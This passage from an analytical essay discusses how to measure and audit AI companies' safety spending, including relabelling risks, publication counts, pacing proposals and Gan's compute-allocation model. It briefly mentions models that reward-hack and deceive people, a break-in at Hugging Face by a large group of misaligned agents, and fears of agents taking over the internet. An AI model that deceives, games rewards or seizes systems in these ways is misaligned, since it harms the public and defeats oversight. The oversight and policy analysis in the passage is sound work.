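There is a case for either way of counting work that improves both safety and usefulness. Leaving it out ignores real safety benefits, such as the drop in made-up facts when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, but counting all of it as safety spending includes work the company would have done anyway to improve its product. The figure that leaves it out is more useful for deciding where outside money would add most.

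### Relabelling and how to catch it

If the government limited computing for capabilities, a company could reclassify some of that computing as safety and keep using it to improve its models. Companies already prefer coupled work because it also helps the product, and this limit would give them a reason to call it safety work. In the example above, a company told to raise its safety share from 5.9% to 17.6% could do so by reclassifying 8 units, without any researcher changing projects.

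Dean and Larsen list capabilities work misclassified as safety work among the problems that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception. A manager whose team reduces reward hacking can honestly describe the work as alignment, and another manager could describe the same work as making the model better at coding. Another of their main worries is computing that the company uses outside its own systems, which its records might miss.

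Their proposed audit has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that its chips run, with the number of chip-hours, who started the job, the code and data involved, and any other jobs or agents that it launched.
2. AI systems and people classify the jobs as capabilities or non-capabilities work. The company converts different types of chip into a common unit and estimates how much computing stood idle.
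3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, choosing them in proportion to the computing they use.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The sample makes large-scale relabelling hard to hide. If 8 of the 12 units in the non-capabilities column were coupled work, about 20 of the 30 sampled projects would be too. The sample could more easily miss smaller amounts. If 5% of the column were mislabelled, there would be about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 projects was mislabelled. Even if the sample included a mislabelled project, a reader would have to recognise it from its description, which is difficult when the work does help safety.

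Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where misreporting has consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires. They would later move the reports to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They think chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves, to avoid signing something false.

They argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut, such as the fall in capabilities work from 66% of computing to 20% in their example of a company that has slowed down. A 6% error would be much less useful for checking the safety share, because 6% of 64 units is 3.8 units, nearly as much as all the non-capabilities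 R&D in their example.

A stricter definition can make relabelling harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work go uncounted. They observe that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They reject it because companies should be able to use their remaining computing for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. If their own definition is too hard to apply, they suggest that removing the exemption for narrow safety work might help. That version makes sense for limiting the speed of AI development, but it would be a strange way to measure safety spending, because a company could do a great deal of safety research and have none of it recognised.

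The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum share of computing for safety research, without asking auditors to decide what counts. Companies would instead have to publish all the code and results from that computing, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its rivals, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse. Companies could still do safety research that also makes their models more useful, but they would lose much of the private benefit. But publication would also spread any capability gains from the work, which some safety researchers want to avoid.

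### Counting papers, people and grants

Outsiders who cannot see how a company uses its computing power can look at what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It gave their titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and estimated how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

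The safety share of posts was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly falling at Anthropic. The post concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is weak, for reasons the post partly acknowledges. The count gives a blog post on a company's front page the same weight as a paper in an index, and Anthropic may just have begun to write more about products such as Claude Code. Anthropic also puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which the count missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Rounding is a particular problem for coupled work, because a title that Gemini rates 55% likely to be about safety counts in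 full, while one at 45% doesn't count at all.

An even larger distortion comes from secrecy, because companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A lab with 6 safety projects and 94 capability projects of equal size might publish all of its safety projects but only 6 of its capability projects. Half its papers would then be about safety, although only 6% of its research is. If it later published more of its capability research, the safety share of its papers would fall even if its priorities stayed the same.

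Counting staff avoids some of this, because researchers whose work stays secret are still on the payroll. It would probably give safety a higher share than counting computing power would, since safety research tends to need fewer chips per person. But it still requires deciding whether people who build graders count as safety staff. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, its safety staff grew substantially under a broad definition, but its number of alignment researchers did not change. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026.

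Outside grants are the easiest of these to verify, because both the donor and the recipient can confirm them. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced a $10 million programme for outside research on aligning very capable AI. Such totals help track how much money independent researchers receive, but they don't show what share of a company's own research spending goes to safety. Grants can also be hard to classify, since a grant for better oversight of AI may pay for a method that companies then use to improve their products.

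The share of computing spent on safety is probably the best of these measures for comparing companies, provided they all use the same definition of safety research and let an auditor see their records. A staff count using that definition would be a useful check. If a company reported that safety received 6% of its computing and 20% of its researchers, the difference might only mean that safety research needs less computing per researcher than its other research. If it reported 20% of its computing and 6% of its researchers, an auditor would have good reason to check how the computing was used.

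### Slowing down to make time for safety

Interest in these measurements grew after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

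Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models to learn about the dangers of later systems with doing psychology on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviors, so researchers can study them directly. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

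Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each company, a step Anthropic took on by itself. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The last step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

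Slowing capabilities research does not by itself raise spending on safety. The think tank IFP defines pacing as moving resources away from risky automated research once that research crosses a threshold. Those resources could go to safety, or to serving customers and building new applications. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, the share of computing used to serve customers rises from about 20% to 51%. That increase uses roughly two-thirds of the computing moved out of capabilities research, which leaves at most about a third for safety and everything else.

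### Who should give up the computing

Gan's model compares two ways a regulator can provide computing for more safety research. The regulator can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer. The model follows one lab for 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts. Computing doubles every six months. With an assumed split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, the baseline chance of catastrophe is 75%, as in Gan's model of competing labs.

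Capability research has diminishing returns. Its speed is proportional to the square root of the computing it uses, so halving its share cuts its speed by 29%. The lab then finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because the lab's supply of computing keeps growing.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. With s as the share of computing that goes to safety, it accumulates at this rate relative to the starting point:

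learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half the learning comes from studying models the lab has already released, which needs no dedicated computing. Raising s from 5% to 14.77% therefore nearly triples the computing used for learning but makes learning only 36% faster. If the extra computing comes from customers' share, 14.77% is the highest constant s that keeps their loss within the regulator's limit of 11.5% of the service they would have received in the 18 months. Customers' share of computing falls from 45% to about 35%.

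Using more of this safety computing early works even better, because early knowledge protects against more of the future danger. This timing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability research. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

Whether to take computing from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips when the lab finishes. If all of them can switch to serving customers, customers' share of the computing rises from 35% to 95%. Customers then lose a lot with every month of delay, so taking computing from them earlier does less harm than slowing the research. If the chips can't switch, customers lose little from a delay, and capability research should contribute. The answer changes at a final customer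 share of 63.5%.

Most of the benefit at this budget comes without a slowdown, which seems to weaken the case for one. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still extremely high, and reducing it much further would require more spending. With three times the budget, customers have already given up so much computing that capability research is the cheaper source of more, whatever happens to the chips. The same is true at the original budget if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing. Gan points out that in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing spending is for something other than serving paying customers. This suggests capability research could be above the 64% threshold, but the 73% also includes safety research and other uses. Gan elsewhere gives 27–38% as the most that paying customers could account for, and at 38% the remainder is 62%, just below the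 threshold.

Amodei argues that researchers can now use extra time well, and the model assumes much of this. In the model, slowing down gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems at the current level. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as that, slowing capability research would increase the total danger. Neither Amodei nor Gan has measured how productive safety research is.

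### When safety work also advances capability

Most of Gan's results assume that safety research is separable from capability research. Under that assumption, moving computing from customers to safety research doesn't change when capabilities advance. If safety research is coupled to capability research, the same transfer speeds up capability research, and dangerous capability levels arrive sooner.

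Gan's figures give a rough estimate of how much of the benefit of safety work is lost when it also advances capability. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. Near the 14.77% allocation, moving one more percentage point of computing from customers to safety lowers H by about 0.033, while one more point of capability research raises it by about 0.008. If a point of safety work also advanced capability as much as a point of capability research does, it would still lower H by about 0.025, three-quarters as much as before.

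On these assumptions, coupled safety work is well worth doing, but less so than separable work from which researchers learn as much about safety. Coupled work would look worse if safety research were less productive than Gan assumes, or if developers chose coupled projects mainly for what they add to the product.

Coupled work also makes it harder to set a rule in advance. Gan finds that a regulator who fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works usually loses little, unless safety work advances capability. In that case, it changes how much service customers lose and therefore how much safety computing fits within the budget. If coupled work helps the lab finish early, customers get better models sooner, and the regulator could have asked for more safety research for the same loss of service. A regulator would need to know how much of a company's safety work was coupled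 before choosing the share, and companies that label their own projects have a reason to understate it.
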